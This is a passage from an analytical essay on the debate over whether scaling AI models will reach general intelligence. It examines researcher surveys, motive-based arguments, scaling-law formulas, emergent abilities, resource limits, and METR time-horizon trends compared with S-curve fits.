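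If skeptics think half their colleagues hold the strong view, they have a reason to keep attacking it, even when the proponents they meet defend a weaker one. Michael and colleagues warn that researchers may also waste effort defending a supposedly provocative position that most people already hold, and that groups of them may argue from premises others never accepted. These guesses are reasonable, but the survey measured researchers' beliefs and did not observe their arguments. The mistake is not limited to academics, since a commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a LessWrong post about the results, had also expected more "scaling maximalists".

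Nobody appears to have repeated the scaling question together with the predictions, so the 30-point gap is known only for 2022. In the nearest successor, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 29% considered current systems intelligent. That is a different question, because someone can hold that today's systems are not intelligent and still expect larger ones to be, or the reverse.

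### Different experts

Skeptics can cite a newer survey. In a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the opinions of 24 senior researchers and questionnaire answers from 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

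Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that learn by acting in an environment. AAAI warns that the respondents on each theme are self-selected. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% comes from somewhere between 150 and 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to answer. They are a useful sample of opinion in a scientific society but cannot represent the whole field, and staff of the companies that train the largest models can have made up only a small part of the sample.

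The wording allows several interpretations. A researcher who gave scaling a 30% chance would presumably have chosen "unlikely", yet a 30% chance of AGI could justify enormous spending. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, nonetheless reported the figure under a headline that called scaling a dead end, and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* drew a similarly strong conclusion. "Scaling up" is also ambiguous. Most of the safety researchers in the forum dispute over AGI by 2030 apparently expected AGI to come from modified versions of today's models. Someone with that view could doubt that scaling alone will be enough and would then count among the 76%.

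In *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP, Barfield (2025) cited the survey as a sign that most academics back LeCun, who had said that just scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. That is a fair reading if it means they share his conclusion, because anyone who doubts that current approaches will scale to AGI must also doubt that language models will. But the question did not cover reasons, so a respondent could have answered "unlikely" because of LeCun's argument about the physical world, Marcus's argument about symbols, or a shortage of electricity.

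The answers also predate the systems of 2026, and researchers' forecasts can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, compares two surveys about high-level machine intelligence, which roughly means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave even odds of it by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the survey a year later. According to the review, answers to such questions vary substantially with the wording, and the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

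These forecasts are compatible with the AAAI result. A person could give even odds of machine intelligence by 2047 and still think that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it, if they expect new ideas in the meantime. So a proponent who says that experts expect AGI within a few decades and a skeptic who says that experts distrust scaling can each accurately cite a survey of AI researchers.

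There is less evidence of how proponents have treated the AAAI survey. On LessWrong, van der Weij posted the 76% figure and remarked on not having seen the report posted anywhere, but one person's impression is too little to show that the forum ignored the survey. In the dispute over AGI by 2030, one commenter relied on other authorities instead, arguing that LeCun was unusual because most winners of the Turing Award for work in AI and most chief scientists at AI companies were far more optimistic about language models.

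Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Barfield that academics and company researchers differ so much because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on them. In 2022, Michael and colleagues found that 82% of academics but only 58% of respondents in industry thought that private firms have too much influence on NLP. Højer and colleagues found that researchers whose goal is to build intelligent systems were more likely to consider the current ones intelligent. Both results fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation, but they fit the opposite one equally well, that people come to believe in what they are working on. To tell the two apart, someone would have to survey the same researchers before and after they changed jobs. In either case, a researcher whose colleagues mostly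 agree about scaling probably hears the objections secondhand.

### Explaining opponents instead of answering them

When opponents seem unmoved by a good argument, people are tempted to ask what is wrong with them, and skeptics have offered detailed answers. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer calls the hunger for deliverance through AI "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". He attributes the excitement about AI to widespread dissatisfaction with modern life and the human tendency to believe that one's own time is special. He compares it to millenarian movements, which expect a sudden end to the world as people know it, and mentions a Xhosa girl who persuaded her community to slaughter its cattle to drive out the British.

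Other skeptics point to financial incentives. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of imminent AGI as one of the narratives that make the industry's present course look inevitable. The skeptic in the forum dispute over AGI by 2030 also cited group loyalty, describing believers as an insular subculture.

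Proponents have their own explanations for skepticism, and a common one is wounded pride. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which proponents often cite, recalls that many computer-chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. When a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, Sutton writes, they "were not good losers". According to deBoer, the political scientist Yascha Mounk sorts skeptical opinions into three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it merely strings together likely words, and that its economic effects are overstated. DeBoer is attacking Mounk's essay, so his summary may not do Mounk justice. But calling a doubt "denial" suggests that the doubter is refusing to face something.

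deBoer's essay also shows how such guesses can derail an argument. He speculated that Mounk was letting language models do most of his writing and felt judged by writers who refuse to. Mounk called the sentence libelous. deBoer added a note in which he accepted Mounk's denial, though he still defended the guess as a natural one. By then the two were arguing about Mounk's writing habits.

Correctly identifying someone's motives doesn't show whether their argument is sound. Suppose that every AI executive predicts AGI purely to raise money. They might still argue that more compute has reliably improved their systems, that nobody has identified an obstacle below human level, and that they can pay for much more compute. Their motives don't affect whether these premises are true. Or suppose that a skeptic has spent a career on symbolic AI and cannot bear to see it lose. The skeptic's resentment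 doesn't affect how well a language model handles unfamiliar problems. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy.

Motives matter when someone asks to be believed without giving evidence that others can check. For example, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the success rates of its own agents. A commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent audit of such figures. It also means that one can infer less from an executive's confidence alone. But it is not a reason to reject an argument whose premises others can check.

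deBoer's diagnosis has a further weakness. He says that everyone is prone to think their own time special, himself included, so this tendency cannot explain why Mounk and Alexander believe in an AI revolution and he does not. Without the psychology, what remains is a real argument: people have predicted sudden transformations throughout history, nearly all of them were wrong, and this prediction is probably wrong too. A proponent can answer that. deBoer himself counts the car and electric light among the technologies that visibly changed the world, so the answer would turn on which past predictions are comparable, and on who bears the burden of proof. The claim that believers want to escape ordinary life gives a proponent nothing to answer except an accusation.

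Preferences and technical beliefs go together, at least on the related question of existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. Those who wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible differed in their technical beliefs from those who wanted AGI never to be built. Wishful thinking could produce this pattern, but so could sound reasoning, since someone who thinks a system would be uncontrollable has good reason not to want it. Disagreement about scaling need not come from wishful thinking either. People with different notions of general intelligence, for example, can draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

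The same study had participants read a short text arguing for a position, which did not significantly change their beliefs. The subject was AI risk, so the result may not apply to scaling, and a short text cannot address each reader's particular objection. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that reading more of each other's work would bring the camps closer to agreement.

### Money and reputation

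Predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy, as Barfield notes. It is much less certain that this commercial interest causes proponents to avoid skeptics' arguments. The belief in scaling may have come first and led to the spending. Amodei formed his view of compute and data four years before he co-founded Anthropic, and Alexander and Patel argue for scaling without working at a company like Anthropic. Skeptics can also have money at stake, as LeCun does in his startup.

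AAAI observes that AI researchers increasingly work in companies because the necessary hardware is easier to get there. A university group with little compute may have much more to contribute if progress needs new ideas than if it comes mainly from compute. This could incline academics toward skepticism, just as investment could incline executives toward optimism. There is no direct evidence for either effect, and the two would partly cancel out because each camp would have a motive for its view.

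Reputations may matter more to the writers who argue most. Kokotajlo's group put a year in the title of its scenario, and Alexander and Marcus argued over the image-generator bet in their headlines. Once a debate is about who won, conceding a point can hurt a writer's reputation more than it would in a seminar. That is a plausible reason for evasive replies, but Marcus still accepted Alexander's win, and the AI Futures Project revised its dates in public.

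### Blogs, podcasts and journals

Every exchange examined so far took place on a blog, a podcast or a forum. The field's history may be part of the reason. According to AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, AI went through several "winters", periods when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists were often skeptical of the field, and before the rise of deep learning many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and outsiders such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so instead.

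That chapter is about the risks of AI, but its explanation also applies to scaling, because a claim about where today's methods will end up is a forecast. Researchers who avoid forecasts on principle will publish little on the question, and people who make forecasts will have to publish them outside academic venues. A proponent looking for the best academic case against (c) may therefore find papers that document particular failures of particular models, with no statement about which failures will last. Much of the best case for (c) is in long posts that no reviewer has checked, and a skeptic will have to look for it there. The norm against forecasting has weakened. AAAI notes that a good number of leading academics have signed public statements about the future of AI, including a 2023 letter that called for a pause in development.

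The venues differ less than this contrast suggests. According to AAAI, researchers in many areas of AI now release papers immediately, before peer review. Academics such as Marcus also blog. Informal venues can also make engagement easier, because a blogger can answer within weeks and a podcast guest within seconds, while a journal might take a year to print a reply. But a blogger can ignore a known objection and keep the audience, because blogs have no equivalent of a journal editor, who can refuse a paper that ignores one.

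Hosts and editors also choose whom the audience hears. deBoer complained that Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, two journalists who host popular podcasts, had interviewed only believers in AI, and that the technology podcast *Hard Fork* regularly had guests with a financial interest in the subject, though he gave no count. Patel favors scaling but has interviewed the skeptics Chollet and Sutton.

Many academics say they want more contact. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the AAAI report, the panel asks how professional researchers can rejoin public conversations from which they may be absent. Of the respondents to that theme, 74% favored a community initiative to hold public debates and post the recordings. A majority also wanted a public repository of AI predictions that someone would check regularly. The chapter gives that figure as 59%, but its breakdown adds up to 69%.

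These answers come from the 36% of respondents who chose the theme, 79% of whom disagreed that the public perception of AI matches reality. Respondents were also asked how the mismatch hinders AI research. The wording presupposed both a mismatch and harm, and 90% named a way. The survey therefore shows a demand for debate mainly among people who think AI is overhyped. It doesn't show how many proponents would take part.

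## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Proponents and skeptics often cite the same scaling laws. Proponents use them to show that progress is predictable, while the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses them to show that it takes extremely large amounts of compute. Both can be right, because the laws relate compute to prediction error and don't include a measure of ability.

### The formula

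For compute spent on pretraining, the law has this form:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−k)

L(C) is the average error per token of the best model a developer can train with compute C. L0 is the error that no model can remove. After the words "she ordered a", many continuations are possible, so even a perfect model must spread its probability among them. The remaining term is the removable error. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent k sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

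Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the removable error by 10^(−k), whatever the starting point. If k is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 11%. Halving it takes 2^(1/k) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

The value 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. Their trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted it without an L0 term, so their curve implies that all the error is removable. They knew this could not be literally true, since text is never fully predictable, but they saw no sign that their models were approaching a floor.

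A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), includes the L0 term and found the same kind of curve for images, video and mathematics problems. Henighan and colleagues interpret L0 as the randomness of the data itself. This assumes that an infinitely large model of the same design, with unlimited data, would match the data exactly. If it would not, part of L0 is a limitation of the design, and a different design could remove that part.

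Researchers found these curves by measurement and are still looking for an explanation. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that each additional word of context reduces uncertainty about the next word by a smaller amount, following a power law. In the paper's account, the shape of the curve comes largely from the statistics of language.

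### How Hoffmann and colleagues changed the law

A developer with more compute can build a larger model or train on more text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. They favored model size even though, in their fits, error falls faster with data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to the reason: a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given error.

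In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They attributed the difference from earlier results partly to the earlier work's fixed training schedule, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had used about the same compute to train Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

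Their formula has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E corresponds to L0. Training compute is roughly 6ND, and if the developer divides it optimally between N and D, both removable terms shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −k, where k = αβ/(α + β). The published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give a k of about 0.15. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about 30%, and halving the error takes about 90 times the compute.

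*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected those numbers. It reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and got a noticeably different fit, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, give a k of about 0.18, so halving the removable error takes about 50 times the compute.

The drop from a million to 50 is less impressive than it sounds, because a formula with a floor leaves much less error to halve. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula gives an error of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and only about 0.16 is removable. A hundred times the compute would lower the total to 1.89. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct token would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%, and no model could exceed 16.2%. The original fit to the same experiments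 puts the removable error at 0.23, almost 50% higher. None of the models in the fit had much more than 16 billion parameters, so any claim about far larger ones is an extrapolation.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The formula describes pretraining, and there is much less public evidence on the other two uses of compute, reinforcement learning and longer answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate the returns. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, spending about 100 times more compute on each answer raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later chart fits this estimate, with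 scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then combined this with older estimates of how training compute trades off against compute used for answering, and concluded that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take roughly a million times more reinforcement learning. The early gains were cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the training bill. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total bill by about 9% if it starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 if it already costs as much as pretraining.

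Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies directly, objecting that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the slopes are based on a handful of points, and that better training algorithms can make the curve steeper. In one study, models trained with a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with compute as those trained with an older one, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of compute spent on answering.

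These objections are good reasons not to rely on the figure of 10,000. They weaken Ord's comparison less, since Epoch AI agrees that longer answers are often the more efficient use of compute when a model can solve the task. The charts also measure test scores rather than prediction error. A score cannot pass 100%, and how steeply it rises depends on how hard the questions are, so nobody can put these results into the pretraining formula.

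### From lower error to new abilities

Scaling laws give proponents the first premise of an argument:

- Prediction error falls predictably as developers add compute.
- Lower error has brought new abilities.
- So more compute will bring more new abilities.

Chinchilla is useful evidence for the second premise, because it used the same compute as Gopher but predicted text better. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench. It did worse on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Both models scored within about 12 percentage points of random guessing on those two, so the losses may be noise, but the scores also show that neither model could do much in either subject.

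*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects more dramatic cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training reached about 2×10^22 floating-point operations, and then the scores jumped.

The strongest case for proponents is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown a single example. Its developers suspected the model's design, or the practice of training it only to predict the next token, and proposed a different design. Their diagnosis was reasonable but wrong, since Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much training compute. But on dozens of BIG-bench tasks, even the largest models of 2022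 still did no better than chance, and Wei and colleagues could only call these tasks candidates for future emergence.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers will see a sudden ability where the model has improved gradually. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the results with continuous measures, but accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

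Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that prediction error was already falling while scores were still flat. They argued that scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no partly correct answers to miss. They also pointed out that no one had been able to use the smooth decline in error to predict when scores would rise.

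Later work partly supports both sides. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that continuous measures remove some jumps but not all. On some tasks, otherwise identical models trained from different random starting points fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, while the average over many runs rises gradually. They also adopt a stricter standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who would call an ability emergent only if researchers can identify a new, simpler mechanism inside the model that explains it. Researchers have not yet applied that test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

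The second premise holds whether abilities grow smoothly or appear suddenly, since larger models did become able to add. But how much a proponent can infer from it depends on which is true. If abilities grow smoothly, a tester with a sensitive enough measure may be able to forecast them, but flat performance on that measure would be evidence that further scaling won't help with that task. If some abilities appear without warning, a skeptic cannot assume that today's failures are permanent, but a proponent cannot say which abilities will appear or whether they will include the ones that general intelligence requires.

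### Diminishing returns

Ord makes the case from diminishing returns in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues published, reducing the error from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Users could clearly notice the improvements, but they look small next to the increase in resources. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three each year. Ord argues that this lowers the constant but does not change the exponent, so the next halving still takes a million times more compute than the last, and he told 80,000 Hours that a third halving would probably be "game over".

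The arithmetic is right if the error curve has no floor. Ord thinks Chinchilla makes the outlook for scaling worse, because the newer curve bends and total error falls more slowly than a power law. But a floor produces such a bend even if the removable error keeps falling as a power law. Whether scaling seems hopeless or merely compute-intensive therefore depends partly on whether we look at total or removable error, neither of which measures intelligence.

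Some of the disagreement is about what "diminishing returns" means. In the economist's sense, every law of this form has diminishing returns, since each additional unit of compute yields a smaller improvement than the one before. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a post on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, reserves the phrase for results worse than the known laws predict. A skeptic who says returns are diminishing and a proponent who denies it can therefore both be right.

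A small reduction in error can turn an unusable product into a useful one. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes.

Average error can also be a poor measure of performance on the tokens that matter. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a proof is correct, and a model's probability of getting that token right rises from 10% to 90%. Its average error falls by only about 0.002. In principle, a model could learn to do mathematics while the curve barely moved, or reduce its error on the other 999 tokens without learning any mathematics.

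Henighan and colleagues studied image models that had nearly stopped improving at predicting images because their error was close to the floor, L0. When the researchers retrained the models to classify photographs, the larger ones still did better, along a smooth curve. The last small part of the removable error apparently still contained useful information. This is good evidence that useful gains can continue as models approach L0, though it comes from small images rather than language.

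Ord accepts a version of the reply. In his Forethought essay, he grants that real-world effects may scale much better than error does, and that a company with enough money might reach "benefits of extreme value" before running out of money. So his argument is mainly about how much compute each improvement takes. To deny (c) on these grounds, a skeptic must also assume that the necessary improvements take more compute than anyone can supply.

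### Data, electricity and money

Training text may be the first resource to run short. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. By the arithmetic LeCun uses, all publicly available text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens. The first model would need most or all of that text, and the second would need about seven to eleven times as much.

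The formula predicts that the shortage of text would do surprisingly little harm. If D stops at 25 trillion tokens and N grows without limit, the corrected fit leaves the error only about 0.03 above the floor. A proponent could conclude that the supply of text is nearly sufficient. But this estimate goes far beyond the range of the experiments, most of which used under 500 billion tokens, and it assumes that the last trillion tokens are as good as the first. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves suspected that larger datasets help only if the quality is high. A skeptic can also note that people learn from far less text. But Ord takes this to show that more efficient methods are possible, and he thinks someone might find one and run it on the data centers the industry has already built.

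Ord illustrates how much compute another large jump from reinforcement learning would take. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors, and by mid-2025 it was apparently using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If another jump as large as those between earlier GPT models takes a million times more compute, xAI would have to replace each processor with five data centers as large as the one it had, and run them on five years of the world's electricity production. This calculation depends on the estimate of a million, which assumes that training algorithms don't improve. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from cheap reinforcement learning after GPT-5. Systems kept improving on checkable tasks through 2026, but companies publish so little about their training that outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from more reinforcement learning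 and how much from better algorithms.

The financial limit on scaling moves every year. Ord cites estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms triple what each unit can do, for a combined twelvefold annual increase in effective compute. At that pace, the millionfold increase in his argument would take less than six years. But nobody can quadruple spending every year indefinitely, and if compute grows more slowly, algorithms have to improve faster to maintain the pace. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in the formula is an abstract quantity of work, so the practical burden also depends on how efficiently physical resources deliver it. Better chips can therefore lower the cost of reaching the same point on the curve without changing the curve.

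A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. The 2026 figures on this recurring cost support the proponents' case. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 but about 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the savings, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them.

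Falling prices help people who want last year's abilities, but (d) depends on what next year's will cost, which those prices do not show. Proponents expect revenue to cover that cost. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (Effective Altruism Forum, February 2026) summarized OpenAI's position as accepting that costs rise exponentially but maintaining that the value delivered does too. If each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, developers can continue until chips, power or data run out. Skeptics infer that the cheap gains are over and that funding may run out before general intelligence arrives.

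### What the law supports

Claim (a), that prediction error keeps falling, is the law itself, and the measurements support it over many orders of magnitude. Claim (b) also depends on separate evidence that lower error goes with higher ability. That evidence is good on average but unreliable for any particular task.

The law has no direct bearing on (c). It includes a floor for error, but no point on the curve marks human-level ability. This is consistent with Alexander's argument about the unknown ceiling, but the law doesn't show that the ceiling is above human level.

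For (c), it matters more whether better prediction of familiar material carries over to unfamiliar problems. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia. Error was slightly higher on the books and Wikipedia, but it fell in parallel with error on the web pages as the models grew. That is encouraging for proponents, but books are not very unfamiliar to a model trained on billions of words of English. Henighan and colleagues tested their models on mathematics problems harder than any in training. Larger models did better, but only to the extent that they also did better on the training problems. Berti and colleagues report that the link between pretraining error and ability can disappear entirely when test problems differ enough from the training data. A skeptic like Chollet would expect this, and a proponent would have to show that the range of familiar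 problems can grow to include nearly all the important ones.

Claim (d) depends on the prediction error at which a model would be generally intelligent, which nobody knows. Given that number, a developer could use the formula to estimate the compute required and compare it with what the world can supply. There may be no such number, because two models with the same average error can differ in what they can do.

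## Extending the trend: exponentials, S-curves and the burden of proof

Scaling laws contain no measure of ability, so people who want to forecast ability usually extend a chart of test results, most often METR's plot of time horizons. METR plots each model by its release date rather than its compute, so anyone who extends the line assumes that compute, algorithms and data will together keep improving as fast as before. Skeptics reply that all such growth flattens eventually. The camps disagree about when that will happen and which side has to prove it.

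### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks and note that for 29% of them METR lacked valid human times and used an expert's figure instead. METR then runs each AI about six times per task and fits a curve to the results:

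ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log2(t)

Here p is the AI's probability of success and t is the task's length in minutes. More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length that makes the right-hand side zero, 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. On a curve through those two points, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. The curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the estimate.

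| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) is the source of the values for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6. They are not all based on the same tasks. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its table that month listed GPT-5 at 214 minutes instead of 137. That table was published before March 3, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Opus 4.6 was first listed at about 14.5 hours, and Aigazine, an AI news site, gives the 95% confidence interval as 6 to 98 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it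 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The original series ended there, and METR's November update used a new, longer set.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post about the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the leading model's horizon would need 3.4 doublings to reach a working month, or about 170 hours. That would happen in mid-2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven.

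### How each side reads the chart

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that proponents of scaling and people worried about AI risk have both treated METR's chart as a sign that AGI is close, and that some chief executives have changed strategy because of it. But Thompson, in an essay on common misreadings of the chart, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, as saying that "people are reading too much into the graph". In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus accepted some of METR's study but objected that an intriguing graph may not mean very much.

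One dispute is about the 50% success bar. An argument published with Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, apparently in a reader's comment, distinguishes two uses of a system that fails half the time. The system may be enormously useful to a programmer who checks every result and discards the failures, but a company that sends the output straight to customers might need 95% to 99.9% reliability. METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In either case, retrying would therefore fix only some of the failures.

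Proponents can answer that a stricter bar lowers the trend line without changing its slope. METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success on its own tasks, and if the slope is the same, a lower starting point only causes a delay. Naam estimates that at 80% success, AI systems can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data and other benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate.

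That reply works only if the horizon on real tasks grows as fast as the one on METR's tasks, and data from OpenAI suggest that this depends on the success rate required. If METR's formula holds for the success rates that OpenAI reported on tasks of two to four and four to eight hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This calculation is rough, because it uses only two success rates at each date and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But it shows how Naam and a proponent could look at the same agents and draw opposite conclusions, because the agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones.

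The other dispute is about the kind of task. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include all the necessary instructions, and a program can score the answers. METR says that a two-hour task should be read as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, since someone who knows the project might finish sooner. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a similar gap. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it expects of employees.

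METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, at very different levels, so the trend is not limited to programming. But in some of those fields, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. A two-hour horizon means little where a ten-minute task can be as hard for an AI as a two-hour one. A proponent who wants to extend the software trend to general intelligence needs separate evidence that progress carries over. The open-ended tasks in METR's November update provide a little of that evidence. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tasks and was not surprised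 that models fell short on them.

### An S-curve through the same points

A sigmoid, or S-curve, grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. Its steepest point is the inflection point, which on the usual symmetrical curve is at half the ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, 9 February 2026) fits such a curve to 15 leading models from METR's data and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint's date.

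The June date implies a ceiling of somewhat more than three hours, if the curve passes near METR's estimates for models released around then. METR had put o3, released in April 2025, at 92 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, at 110. The newest model in the fit was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, although METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December.

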